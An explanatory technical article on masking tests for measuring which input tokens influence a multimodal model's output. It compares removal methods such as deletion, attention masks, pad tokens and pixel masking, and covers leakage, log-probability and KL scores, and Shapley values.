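# Masking input tokens to measure what influences a multimodal model's output

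## What a masking test does and what it assumes

A masking test measures how much one part of a model's input influences the model's output. An experimenter hides that part, runs the model again and compares the new output with the original. The experimenter treats a larger difference as a sign of greater influence. The simplest version needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers have applied masking tests to image classifiers, language models and, more recently, multimodal models, which accept text together with images, video or audio.

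With multimodal models, people usually want to know whether an answer came from the picture or from the wording of the question. In *LVLM-Interpret*, for example, Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) showed a single picture of a garbage truck to LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and asked about the truck's door. LLaVA answered "yes, the door is open" to one phrasing and "yes, the door is closed" to another. Either answer alone would seem to be based on the picture.

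### How a picture and an instruction enter one sequence

Most current multimodal models are built around a transformer, a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of a word. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. Every later step works on these vectors.

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical way a multimodal model processes an image. A visual encoder extracts features from the image, and a projector converts them into vectors compatible with the text embeddings. These vectors are the image tokens, usually one for each small patch of the picture. The language model then receives the system instructions, image tokens and user's text as a single sequence.

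Suppose a model receives a picture of a red cup and a blue cup on a table, with the instruction "Name the cup that is not red". The correct answer is "blue". The input sequence consists of some system tokens, the image tokens for the two cups and the table around them, and then the instruction tokens "Name", "the", "cup", "that", "is", "not", "red".

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention moves information between positions. For the token at position $i$, the model computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for each position $j$ that it can draw on. The weights add up to 1. The model then forms the weighted sum

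$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the vector at position $j$, and adds the result to the vector at position $i$. When token $i$ takes in information from token $j$ in this way, researchers say that $i$ "attends to" or "reads" $j$. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own weights.

The condition $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, or left-to-right, so a token can attend to itself and earlier tokens but never to later ones. As *From Vision to Language* (2026) points out, image tokens placed before the text cannot attend to it. In the cup example, the language model therefore computes the same vectors for the image tokens whatever the question is. The instruction tokens come later and can attend to the image, so information about the cups can reach the answer directly from the image tokens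 or through instruction tokens that have attended to them. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that current models use both routes, depending on the task.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, write the probability of the token at step $t$ as $p(y_t \mid x, \text{Prompt}, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the image and $y_{<t}$ is the answer tokens already generated. The model generates a longer answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the sequence before predicting the next. In the cups example, one step is enough if "blue" is a single token.

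### One test on the cups

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much the word "red" in the instruction influences the answer. The experimenter first runs the model on the full input and records the next-token distribution, then replaces "red" with a neutral placeholder and runs the model again, leaving the picture, the other words and the model's weights unchanged. This replacement is one of several masking operators, which differ in what they leave behind. The following probabilities are invented for illustration.

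| Next token | Full input | "red" masked |
|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| red | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| all other tokens together | 0.04 | 0.10 |

This result makes sense because the instruction still rules out a colour but no longer specifies which one, so the model has no basis for choosing between the cups.

Two quantities commonly express such a change. The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of its probability, here the natural logarithm:

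"blue" goes from $\ln 0.90 \approx -0.11$ to $\ln 0.45 \approx -0.80$, a drop of 0.69.

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so a fall in probability from 0.02 to 0.01 would count as the same drop as any other halving. The log probabilities of successive tokens can also be added together, which is convenient when the answer is a sentence.

The log-probability follows one chosen token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution $P$ from the full input with the distribution $Q$ from the masked one. It is the sum of $P(k)\ln\big(P(k)/Q(k)\big)$ over all outcomes $k$:

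$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.45} + 0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.45} + 0.04\ln\frac{0.04}{0.10} \approx 0.47$.

It equals zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes the value to about 0.69 in this example. Either quantity can serve as an influence score, a number that represents the hidden token's effect, and the two can rank tokens differently.

### Why masking is an intervention and attention is not

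The experimenter in the cup test changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are identical except that one lacks some factor. Psychologists call the same reasoning a subtractive counterfactual. The paper distinguishes causes of the model's behaviour from causes in the world. The cup test concerns what leads the model to output "blue", whatever colour the cup is. Because the next-token distribution is a fixed function of the input, random sampling doesn't affect the result when the experimenter compares distributions.

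Unlike a masking test, a map of attention weights describes a single run of the model. It gives no direct information about what the model would have done with another input. A large weight does not always mean that much information is transferred, because the weight multiplies a vector that may be close to zero.

Kang and colleagues found such a case in multimodal models. Certain image tokens, mostly in the background, draw high attention no matter which word the model is processing, so ranking image tokens by attention weight would put them near the top. The researchers call these visual sink tokens and identify them by extreme values in a few fixed dimensions of their vectors. They then stopped the text tokens from attending to the sink tokens, a technique called attention blocking, which leaves the input itself intact. Performance hardly changed, but it fell significantly when they blocked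 the same number of randomly chosen image tokens.

Earlier work on text models points the same way, though less uniformly. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, removed words one at a time and compared the change in output with each word's attention weight. The survey *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their result as no consistent correlation, and adds that quite different attention weights could produce similar outputs. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, manipulated the attention weights in trained text classifiers and reached a milder conclusion, that attention "noisily predicts" a component's importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. A disagreement between attention and word removal is evidence against attention only if the removal scores are sound, and Jain and Wallace themselves call such measures insufficient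 for interpreting a neural model.

Some tools try to predict the result of an intervention from attention alone. For the answer "The man's shirt is yellow", Stan and colleagues take the 50 image tokens with the highest attention. They then use the last layer's weights to derive a smaller set that, if masked, should make the model name another colour. This prediction is a useful hypothesis, but only running the model on the masked image can confirm it.

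Even a clean intervention shows only what the model does without a component, and models can compensate for the loss. Salazar and colleagues found that when they disrupted the direct route from image to answer, models could switch to the route through the instruction tokens and keep their accuracy. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that the model made no use of the blocked route in the normal run. The discussion below concerns the opposite inference, that a changed output means the model relied on the hidden token.

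### From grey squares to erased words

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran an influential early version of the test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or merely used the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". A second picture, of a car, showed that internal activity can be misleading. The strongest feature in an upper layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

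Masking can be applied to words as well as image regions by leaving a word out. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, studied a network trained on pictures and their captions, with one part predicting features of the image and another predicting the next word. Their omission score is one minus the cosine similarity between the network's representations of a sentence with and without a given word. The distance between "the black dog is running" and "the dog is running" gives the importance of "black". For a caption about a baby on a bed with a laptop, the full sentence retrieved a fitting picture, but the sentence without "baby" retrieved one of a grown man lying on a bed. The part that predicted images was affected mainly by the loss of nouns. The part that predicted words was affected more evenly by the loss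 of different kinds of words, including function words, so a word's importance depended on what the network had to predict.

In the same year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, extended the procedure to single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units and whole words. They scored a word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when it was erased. In film reviews, words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" scored highest. Some words had negative scores because the model did better without them, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a negative word inside strong praise. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a decision, since a decision may depend on a phrase whose influence no single deletion can reveal.

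The caption generators studied in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators* (2018) could not run without an image, so instead of omitting it, the experimenters substituted a different one and measured how much the internal representation and the word probabilities changed. By 2020, Covert and colleagues had described 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results for each part.

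The test is still used on current systems. Chen and colleagues remove image regions from the input to models such as Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 and record how the probability of chosen answer tokens changes. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a word-by-word version for language models answering questions about cause and effect. Removing a single token sometimes reduced accuracy from perfect to zero, and some of the tokens whose removal had a large effect would seem unimportant to a human reader. Removing other tokens improved accuracy. The paper takes this as a strong indication that the models exploit superficial patterns in the wording. That may well be correct, but the accuracy figures alone do not establish it.

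### The four premises

To get from "the output changed" to "the model relied on this token", an experimenter has to accept four premises.

1. **The mask removes the token's content and nothing else.** Putting a placeholder where "red" stood takes away the colour word without adding a signal of its own or disturbing the tokens around it. Covert and colleagues note that it is far from obvious how to withhold one part of an input while retaining the rest.
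2. **The remaining input asks the same thing, minus that content.** "Name the cup that is not …" is still the original request with one detail missing, and has not become a request for something else.
3. **The model treats the masked input as it treats ordinary inputs.** The second run shows how the model normally behaves when it lacks a piece of information, as opposed to how it behaves when it meets a strange sequence.
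4. **The size of the change measures the size of the influence.** A drop of 0.69 in log-probability means that "red" mattered more than a word whose removal costs 0.10.

Any of these assumptions can be wrong, and the probability of "blue" can then halve or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with how much the model relied on "red".

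## Ways of removing a token from the input

Besides its content, a token in a transformer's input has a position index, which the model uses to work out word order and distance. It also makes the sequence one token longer and competes for attention, since any weight on one token is lost to the others. A masking operator is the exact procedure an experimenter uses to remove or neutralise a token. The first premise is that a mask removes only the token's content, but the common operators differ in how many of these other properties they also remove.

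To make the differences easier to follow, suppose the cup input consists of 10 system tokens, 576 image tokens and the seven instruction tokens. "Name" is then at position 587, "not" at 592 and "red" at 593. Position 594 holds a marker that opens the model's turn, as in most chat models, and the model predicts the first answer token from that position.

### Deletion and the tokens that follow

The most literal operator is deletion, which takes the token out and closes up the sequence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) calls it "slice out". Deleting "red" leaves "Name the cup that is not", and the marker moves from position 594 to 593. No symbol marks the missing word, but the sentence is visibly incomplete. Deleting "not" leaves no sign, because "Name the cup that is red" is a normal request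 for the other cup.

Deleting a token lowers the position of every later token by one. This is a small change for a single word, but deleting all 576 image tokens moves "Name" from position 587 to 11, directly after the system tokens. Deleting a few image tokens can also distort the layout of the image. In a model that numbers patches row by row, deleting one patch gives each later patch the index of the patch before it, so the first patch of a lower row gets the index of the last patch in the row above.

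The experimenter can avoid the shift by deleting the token without renumbering the others. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, did this with vision transformers, image classifiers that cut a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and process them as tokens. They added the position information before dropping the unwanted tokens. A cup at the lower left therefore stays there, and the numbering has a gap where the missing patches were.

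A long gap in the position indices can itself lower a model's accuracy. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) placed a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long stretch of neutral filler and tested whether small language models could complete the code. In one condition, the models could read the filler. In another, Liu hid the filler but left the position indices unchanged. At a length of about 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 96 to 99% of trials with the filler visible, but in only 48 to 54% with it hidden. Liu attributes the drop to the absence of such long jumps in position during training.

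Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) interpreted the same kind of result differently in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They inserted irrelevant tokens between a problem and its question, masked all of them and still found lower accuracy, which they took as evidence that length alone hurts. Liu reproduced the loss on multiple-choice exam questions but had no comparison with visible filler there beyond 4,096 tokens, so the dispute remains open for reasoning tasks. The dispute hardly matters for a masking test, because under either interpretation the measured change includes an effect unrelated to the hidden content. That effect is probably small for the 576 positions of one picture. It also varies between models, and Qwen2.5-0.5B lost much less accuracy than the larger model in its family.

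### Attention masks, and when they equal deletion

An attention mask leaves the token in the sequence but prevents the other tokens from reading it. In each layer the model computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how strongly token $i$ should attend to token $j$, then converts the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} .$$

To hide token $j$, the software sets the attention score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every query token $i$ in every layer. Then $e^{s_{ij}} = 0$, so the token drops out of the sum and the remaining weights again add up to 1. The only trace left is a gap in the position numbers. Attention blocking does the same only for chosen query tokens or layers, to trace how information moves through the model.

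The marker at the end of the cup input matters because the model predicts the answer from the last token's vector. Attention adds information to that vector, but an attention mask cannot remove what the vector contained from the start. If "red" were the last token, hiding it from all other tokens would therefore leave the prediction unchanged, however much the prediction depended on the word.

Deleting tokens while keeping the positions of the rest fixed can be mathematically equivalent to masking them in attention. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *ASTERISM* to measure how much each token of an answer to a question about several images depends on having more than one image. For each image $k$, they delete the image tokens of all other images and keep the text, the tokens that open and close each image, and the position indices of everything that remains. They state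 that, in exact arithmetic, this gives the same log-probabilities as masking the deleted tokens in the attention layers.

Masking tokens in attention gives the same result as deleting them if the kept tokens retain their original positions. In both cases, the kept tokens enter the first layer with the same vectors and position indices, so their scores for one another are identical. The hidden tokens add zero to the sum in the attention formula when masked and are absent from it when deleted, so every kept token gets the same weights and the same new vector. The other operations in a standard layer work on each position separately, so the kept tokens also enter the second layer with identical vectors, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. In practice, rounding can produce tiny differences. Liu found that deletion with preserved positions agreed with an explicit attention mask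 on a Llama model.

Deleting a token and masking attention to it are not equivalent if the experimenter renumbers the remaining tokens to close the gap, since that changes their position indices and therefore the attention scores, or if the mask covers only some layers. They also differ in models with linear attention, such as Qwen3.5-9B, which uses it in three of every four layers of its language model. A linear-attention layer maintains a running state that each token updates. Deleting a token removes it from that state, but masking it in the ordinary attention layers does not.

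Suppose now that the two cups are in separate photographs. Deleting the second photograph's image tokens removes the blue cup but leaves the opening and closing markers, which still indicate that the prompt had two pictures. These leftover markers may affect the model's answer. Cho and colleagues correct for part of this effect by comparing each answer token's change with the average change over the answer, which cancels any shift common to all the tokens.

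### Mask tokens and pad tokens

Other methods replace the token with a substitute. This preserves the input's length and all token positions, but the model can respond to the substitute itself.

Some vocabularies contain a mask token, an entry reserved for marking a gap. BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained to predict selected tokens in a text from the words on both sides, after most of the selected tokens had been replaced with the mask token. For a model trained this way, "Name the cup that is not" followed by a mask token resembles the training data, and the mask token's vector has learned to represent a missing word.

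Most models that generate text, including the language models inside most multimodal systems, learn to predict each token from the ones before it. The model can't attend to the token it is predicting, so training needs no placeholder to hide that token, and the vocabulary usually has no mask token. If an experimenter types "[mask]", the model receives a few ordinary text tokens and may treat them as part of the request, for instance as a blank to fill in.

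Even BERT, which is pretrained with mask tokens, is usually then trained for a particular task on data that contain none. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves a lone mask token, so the model always makes the same prediction, and the test would compare every word against it. No task example taught the model what to output for that input, so the prediction depends largely on the model's design and training settings. Even so, mask tokens and attention masks disturbed their text classifiers less than the other removal methods they tried.

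A pad token is the usual substitute where no mask token exists. Pad tokens normally fill out the sequences in a batch to equal length, and the software hides them from attention, so training may have barely adjusted the pad token's vector. Replacing "red" at position 593 with a visible pad token keeps the marker at 594, but the model then reads a vector that it has seldom or never had to use. If the software automatically hides every pad token, the replacement acts as an attention mask, even if the experimenter didn't intend it to.

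A visible placeholder picks up information from other tokens. From the first layer onward, the placeholder at position 593 attends to the image and the earlier words, and the marker can then get that information by attending to the placeholder.

### Zero vectors, mean vectors and whitespace

An experimenter with access to the embeddings can replace the token's vector with zeros. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) does this for image regions and replaces words with a mask token. It averages the results of this procedure with those from deletion and an attention mask. The average depends less on any single method, but it hides differences between the methods' results.

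A token replaced with a zero vector still takes up attention. In a model without bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its results), every token that attends to it in the first layer gives it a score of 0, which adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax total rather than nothing. If a token attends to only two others, with scores of 2 and 0, they receive 88% and 12% of the weight. Adding a zero-vector token reduces these shares to 79% and 11%, and the remaining 11% or so goes to a position that supplies nothing. An attention mask would have left the shares at 88% and 12%.

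A position set to a zero vector also takes in information from other tokens, because in the first layer it attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. In models with bias terms, even the choice of zero as a starting point is arbitrary. Jain and colleagues raise the same objection to black pixels, which experimenters often choose because they expect inputs near zero to be neutral.

A token's embedding can be replaced with a mean vector, which is the average of many embeddings, such as those of the whole vocabulary. Replacing "red" with this vector removes the particular colour but keeps whatever all tokens have in common. The vector usually matches no actual word. For image tokens in a picture of two cups, a mean over thousands of unrelated pictures contains nothing specific to the cups, but a mean over that picture's own tokens retains a little information about both.

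Replacing a token with spaces can disrupt the input, even though human readers skip whitespace. If spaces replace "red", the instruction breaks off after "not". The number of tokens may also change, because many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, merge several spaces into one token.

Models do not always ignore whitespace. Du and colleagues inserted it between problems and questions. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model correctly restated that $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = x_1$, but then answered that it did not know $x_2$. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 7,500 whitespace tokens lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 by 41.7 percentage points and that of GPT-4o by only 2.1. Gemini improved on a set of school mathematics problems. Liu compared whitespace with neutral text on MMLU. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text up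 to a length of 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% with whitespace up to the same length. Whitespace did not cause a comparable drop at 2,048 tokens. These tests used long stretches of whitespace, so they provide little evidence about the effect of blanking out one word, but they show that whitespace cannot be assumed to be neutral.

### Blacked-out, grey and blurred patches

With pictures, experimenters often change the pixels before the visual encoder processes them. Blacking out the patches that show the blue cup removes its colour and texture while keeping the number and positions of the image tokens, but it also adds a black shape to the picture. If the mask follows the cup's outline, the shape still shows that there was a cup. A rectangular mask leaves a red cup next to a black object, so "black" becomes a reasonable answer to "Name the cup that is not red".

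Jain and colleagues blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. Depending on which patches were missing, the network's labels included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". A picture covered in black squares does look somewhat like a crossword puzzle. When the researchers dropped the corresponding tokens from a vision transformer's input, its label either stayed the same or fit the part of the image that was still visible.

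That comparison changes both the model and the operator, so the researchers also tested the vision transformer with blacked-out patches. It was still much more robust than ResNet-50, and more robust again when they dropped the tokens instead. The operator therefore accounts for only part of the difference.

Dropping tokens usually cannot remove an object exactly, because objects do not follow the patch grid. If the edge of a cup crosses a patch, the experimenter has to remove the whole patch or leave part of the cup. Jain and colleagues removed every token that touched the region, which removed slightly more of the picture than masking the region's pixels did.

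Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves some information in the image. In the same study, the researchers could still roughly tell what was in a picture after blurring all of it. Blurred patches affected ResNet-50 less strongly than plain colours did, but they still had an effect. Blur would be a poor choice for the cup question because the answer depends on the cup's colour, and a blurred blue cup still looks blue.

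Covering a whole image with uniform grey leaves no outline inside it. Cho and colleagues greyed out all but one image to test whether models answer multi-image questions from a single image. This kept the number, order and size of the images unchanged. On questions that their audit had judged answerable from one image or from the text alone, a single visible image recovered a median of 78% of the accuracy gained by adding all the images to the text. On questions that needed several images, it recovered 18%. The gap also appeared when they deleted the image tokens instead of using grey, so the grey surfaces probably did not cause it.

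### Masking after the model has mixed the tokens

All of these operators can fail to remove a token's information if the experimenter applies them after tokens have attended to one another. This problem, called leakage, occurs because other tokens may already carry some of the information, which remains after the token's own vector is removed.

In any multimodal model with a separate visual encoder, information about one part of an image can spread to the tokens for other parts, because the patches usually attend to one another inside the encoder. If an experimenter deletes a blue cup's image tokens after encoding, the tokens for the table beside it may still contain information about something blue. Blacking out the pixels before encoding prevents this, but the black shape can affect all the other image tokens. Jain and colleagues avoided both problems by dropping tokens before the encoder's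 first attention layer. In the single-image inputs of *ASTERISM*, the encoder processes only the remaining image, so its tokens can't contain information about the others.

Text-to-image models make leakage visible. In these systems a text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and a second model, the diffusion model, generates a picture from those vectors. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, intervene between the two stages. They encode the whole prompt, which gives the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_N$. Separately, they encode a sequence of nothing but pad tokens, which gives $p_1, \dots, p_N$. For a chosen set of tokens $S$ they then construct

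$$\tilde{t}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S, \\ p_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and have the diffusion model generate a picture from the result. A vision-language model judges what the picture shows.

In one experiment, researchers encoded the prompt "a pool by a table" and then kept only the vector for "pool". The resulting image showed a pool table. When they did the same with "a pool by a chair", the image showed a swimming pool. The vector for "table" had been removed, but the vector for "pool" had already taken on some of the meaning of "table" during encoding.

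Kaplan and colleagues found that such traces between separate items were uncommon. In about 11% of 15,950 pairs of items from the same prompt, one item was visibly present in the other's vector. The vector of "dog" in "a green dog", for example, carried no visible green. The 11% figure is approximate because it counts only what appears in a generated picture and because the judging model agreed with human annotators in 81% of sampled cases.

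Information moved much more regularly within a single word or name. The encoder splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only the vector of "lic" produces a pelican by itself. When the researchers masked all the tokens that could not represent their item alone, 98% of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did. A masking test at this stage would give "pe" and "an" scores near zero. Those scores would be correct for the diffusion model, which can do without the two vectors, but wrong for the word as a whole, because the encoder needed all three pieces to recognise a pelican.

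The direction of attention determines which tokens can carry traces of a masked one. The main encoder in these experiments is bidirectional, and information flowed about equally often to earlier and to later items. In a left-to-right model, only later tokens can carry traces. If an experimenter masks "not" in the cup instruction from the tenth layer onward in such a model, "red" has already attended to it in nine layers and may represent "not red", while "cup" has no information about it because it comes earlier. Removing "not" completely requires masking it before the first layer.

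The table summarises the operators as they apply to the cup input.

| Operator | What it removes | What remains | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, gap closed | Content, position and one unit of length | The other tokens, renumbered | Later tokens shift; the sentence may break or become a different normal request |
| Deletion, positions fixed | Content and the token's share of attention | A gap in the numbering; any image markers | Long gaps are unfamiliar |
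| Attention mask in every layer | The same as deletion with fixed positions | The same gap | No effect on the last token's own vector; linear-attention layers need separate treatment |
| Mask token | Content | Position, length and an explicit sign of a gap | Unfamiliar to most left-to-right models and absent from most task data |
| Pad token | Content | Position and length | Barely trained vector if visible; acts as an attention mask if hidden |
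| Zero vector | Content, in the first layer | Position, length and a share of attention | Dilutes other tokens' weights; fills with earlier content |
| Mean vector | Specific content | Position, length and what the averaged tokens share | Matches no real token; may reintroduce parts of the same picture |
| Whitespace | Content | Roughly the position and length | Token count may change; long stretches can reduce accuracy sharply |
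| Black or grey pixels | Colour and texture | Number and positions of image tokens; sometimes the outline | The model may treat the covered area as an object; surrounding image tokens change |
| Blurred pixels | Fine detail | Colour, rough shape and position | Much of the content survives |
| Pad vector swapped in after encoding | The token's own encoded vector | Position, length and traces in other tokens | Understates how much the encoder needed the token |

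## Turning masked runs into a measure of influence

An experimenter runs the model on the full and the masked input, then computes how much the output changed. The fourth premise is that the size of this change measures the size of the influence. Whether it does depends on which measure of change the experimenter uses and which other tokens were left unmasked.

### Log-probability, divergence and accuracy

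The drop in log-probability, 0.69 for "blue" when "red" was masked, can also be negative, which means that masking made the answer more likely. The KL divergence is never negative, so it shows that the model's output changed, but not whether the answer became more or less likely.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose masking some other word leaves "blue" at 0.90, lowers "red" from 0.06 to 0.01 and raises all other tokens together from 0.04 to 0.09. The drop for "blue" is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.075. The drop is the score needed to explain why the model answered "blue", while the KL divergence is better for finding out whether the model used the masked word at all. Some reinforcement-learning methods use a token-by-token score of this kind, with the image masked, to measure visual dependency.

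The change in task success, usually accuracy, is the easiest score to understand and the coarsest. If masking lowers the probability of the correct answer, "blue", from 0.90 to 0.50 and raises that of "red" to 0.40, the model still answers correctly and accuracy does not change. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) points out a worse problem. If a model misreads the picture and answers wrongly, its accuracy on that question is 0 with the image and probably 0 without it. The lack of change suggests that the image had no influence, although the model relied on it.

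Accuracy also fails when the task is to decide whether a caption matches a picture. Given a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model reports a mismatch. It will probably report a mismatch again when the photograph is missing, so the difference in accuracy is zero even if the model compared the two when it had both.

Some drops in accuracy reflect the task more than the model. LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019, answered 72.5% of questions correctly on VQA, a standard set of questions about pictures. It scored 31% without the image and 8% without the text. Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model can tell from the words "How many" that the answer is a number, but it can't tell from the picture alone what the question is.

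Small test sets make the measured effect of masking noisy. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) masked the questions in a multiple-choice test about videos but left the videos and answer options visible. One model, LLaVA-Video, improved from 0.72 to 0.76 accuracy on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset, which is only two more correct answers.

### Keeping a long answer fixed

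When an answer has many tokens, the masked model may generate different text, and the experimenter would then have to judge whether "the blue one" and "blue" mean the same thing. The usual solution is to generate the answer once from the full input and keep it fixed. The experimenter then computes how probable those same tokens are under the masked input:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

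where $x$ is the whole input, masked or not, and $y_{<t}$ always comes from the original answer. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

The sum of log-probabilities grows in magnitude with the length of the answer. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore average the log-probabilities when they evaluate explanations of long responses, then convert the average back into a probability. Chen and colleagues add up the probabilities instead of their logarithms, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 barely changes the total, though it would clearly change a sum of logarithms.

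Many tokens in a long answer barely depend on the image, so averaging over all tokens can hide a strong effect on a few. Chen and colleagues therefore also report results for "sensitive tokens" alone, which they define as those whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked.

The earlier words of a fixed answer also help the model predict the later ones. Suppose the model wrote "The cups are red and blue, so the answer is blue", and the experimenter masks the picture and scores only the last word. The model can infer that word from the instruction and the first half of the sentence, so the score barely drops, even though the picture determined the first half. Scoring the whole sentence captures this influence, because masking the picture makes the first "blue" much less likely.

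In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a police officer's cap influences the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Counting only the direct connection to the answer ranked the cap 164th among 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the generated words moved it to 51st, and adding up all paths moved it to 2nd. These ranks come from signals inside the model, not from masked runs, but a masking score for the final words of a frozen answer also misses influence that passes through earlier generated words.

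### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

Hiding a token measures necessity, which is how much the answer suffers without it. Hiding everything else measures sufficiency, which is how far the token can support the answer by itself. Chen and colleagues use both in EAGLE, a method that searches for the image regions behind an answer. For a set of regions $S$ from the full set $V$, they compute

$$\text{sufficiency} = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S), \qquad \text{necessity} = \sum_t \big(1 - p(y_t \mid V \setminus S)\big),$$

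with the prompt and the earlier answer tokens visible in both cases. They call the first quantity the insight score.

Masking tokens separately can give a different result from masking them together when they repeat each other's information. Take the instruction "Name the cup that is not red. Do not name the red cup." Masking either "red" leaves the other in place, so "blue" remains about as likely as before. Masking both might produce the full drop of 0.69. Masking one token at a time would therefore give both words a score of zero, as if the colour didn't matter.

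Hiding inputs one at a time understates the influence of information they share, but it overstates influence when the model needs two pieces of evidence together. If a question asks for the sum of two dice, the model has to guess when either die is hidden. Suppose hiding either die has an effect of 0.69, and hiding both has the same effect. The two individual scores then add up to 1.38, twice the effect of hiding both dice.

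EAGLE's results show that the two criteria select different regions. To evaluate a ranking of regions, researchers remove the regions from highest-ranked to lowest and track the answer's score. They then start from a masked image and restore the regions in the same order, again tracking the score. A good ranking gives a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. The following results are for captions by Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

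| Search criterion | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

Each criterion used alone does well on the curve it resembles. This resemblance also weakens the comparison with rival methods, because EAGLE searches directly for regions that raise the insertion curve and lower the deletion curve.

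### Shapley values for an image and a text

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, are one way to divide a joint effect. Each part of the input counts as a player, and the output is what the players achieve together. With only an image and a text, four runs are enough to calculate the values. The log-probabilities below are for the original answer and are invented.

| Visible to the model | Log-probability | Drop from full input |
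|---|---|---|
| Image and text | −0.2 | 0 |
| Text only | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| Image only | −2.2 | 2.0 |
| Neither | −3.0 | 2.8 |

Start with both masked and restore them in turn. If the image comes first, it raises the log-probability from −3.0 to −2.2, a gain of 0.8, and the text then adds 2.0. If the text comes first, it adds 1.6 and the image then adds 1.2. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

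- image: $(0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1.0$
- text: $(2.0 + 1.6)/2 = 1.8$

The two values add up to 2.8, the full effect of masking everything. The image's modality share is $1.0/2.8$, or about 36%. Yuan and colleagues write the same calculation in terms of the drops:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T), \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I),$$

where $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ are the drops with the image, the text and both masked.

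With more players, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be restored:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{P} \big( v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \big).$$

Here $P$ runs over all orders of the $n$ players, $P_i$ is the set restored before player $i$, and $v$ is the model's output when only the listed players are visible. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total effect, players with equal contributions get equal values, a player that never changes the output gets zero, and each player's value in a sum of two games is the sum of its values in the two games.

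Shapley values correct both errors of single deletions, but they hide the difference between them. For the repeated word "red", the drop is 0 when either occurrence is masked alone and 0.69 when both are masked, and each occurrence gets a Shapley value of about 0.35. For the two dice, the drop is 0.69 whether one or both are masked, and each die also gets about 0.35. The two cases differ only in their separate drops, which are lost if only the Shapley values are published. The quantity $D_1 + D_2 - D_{12}$ is −0.69 for the repeated word and +0.69 for the dice. In the example of image and text it is $1.2 + 2.0 - 2.8 = 0.4$, so the two inputs partly depend on each other, as expected for a picture and a question about it.

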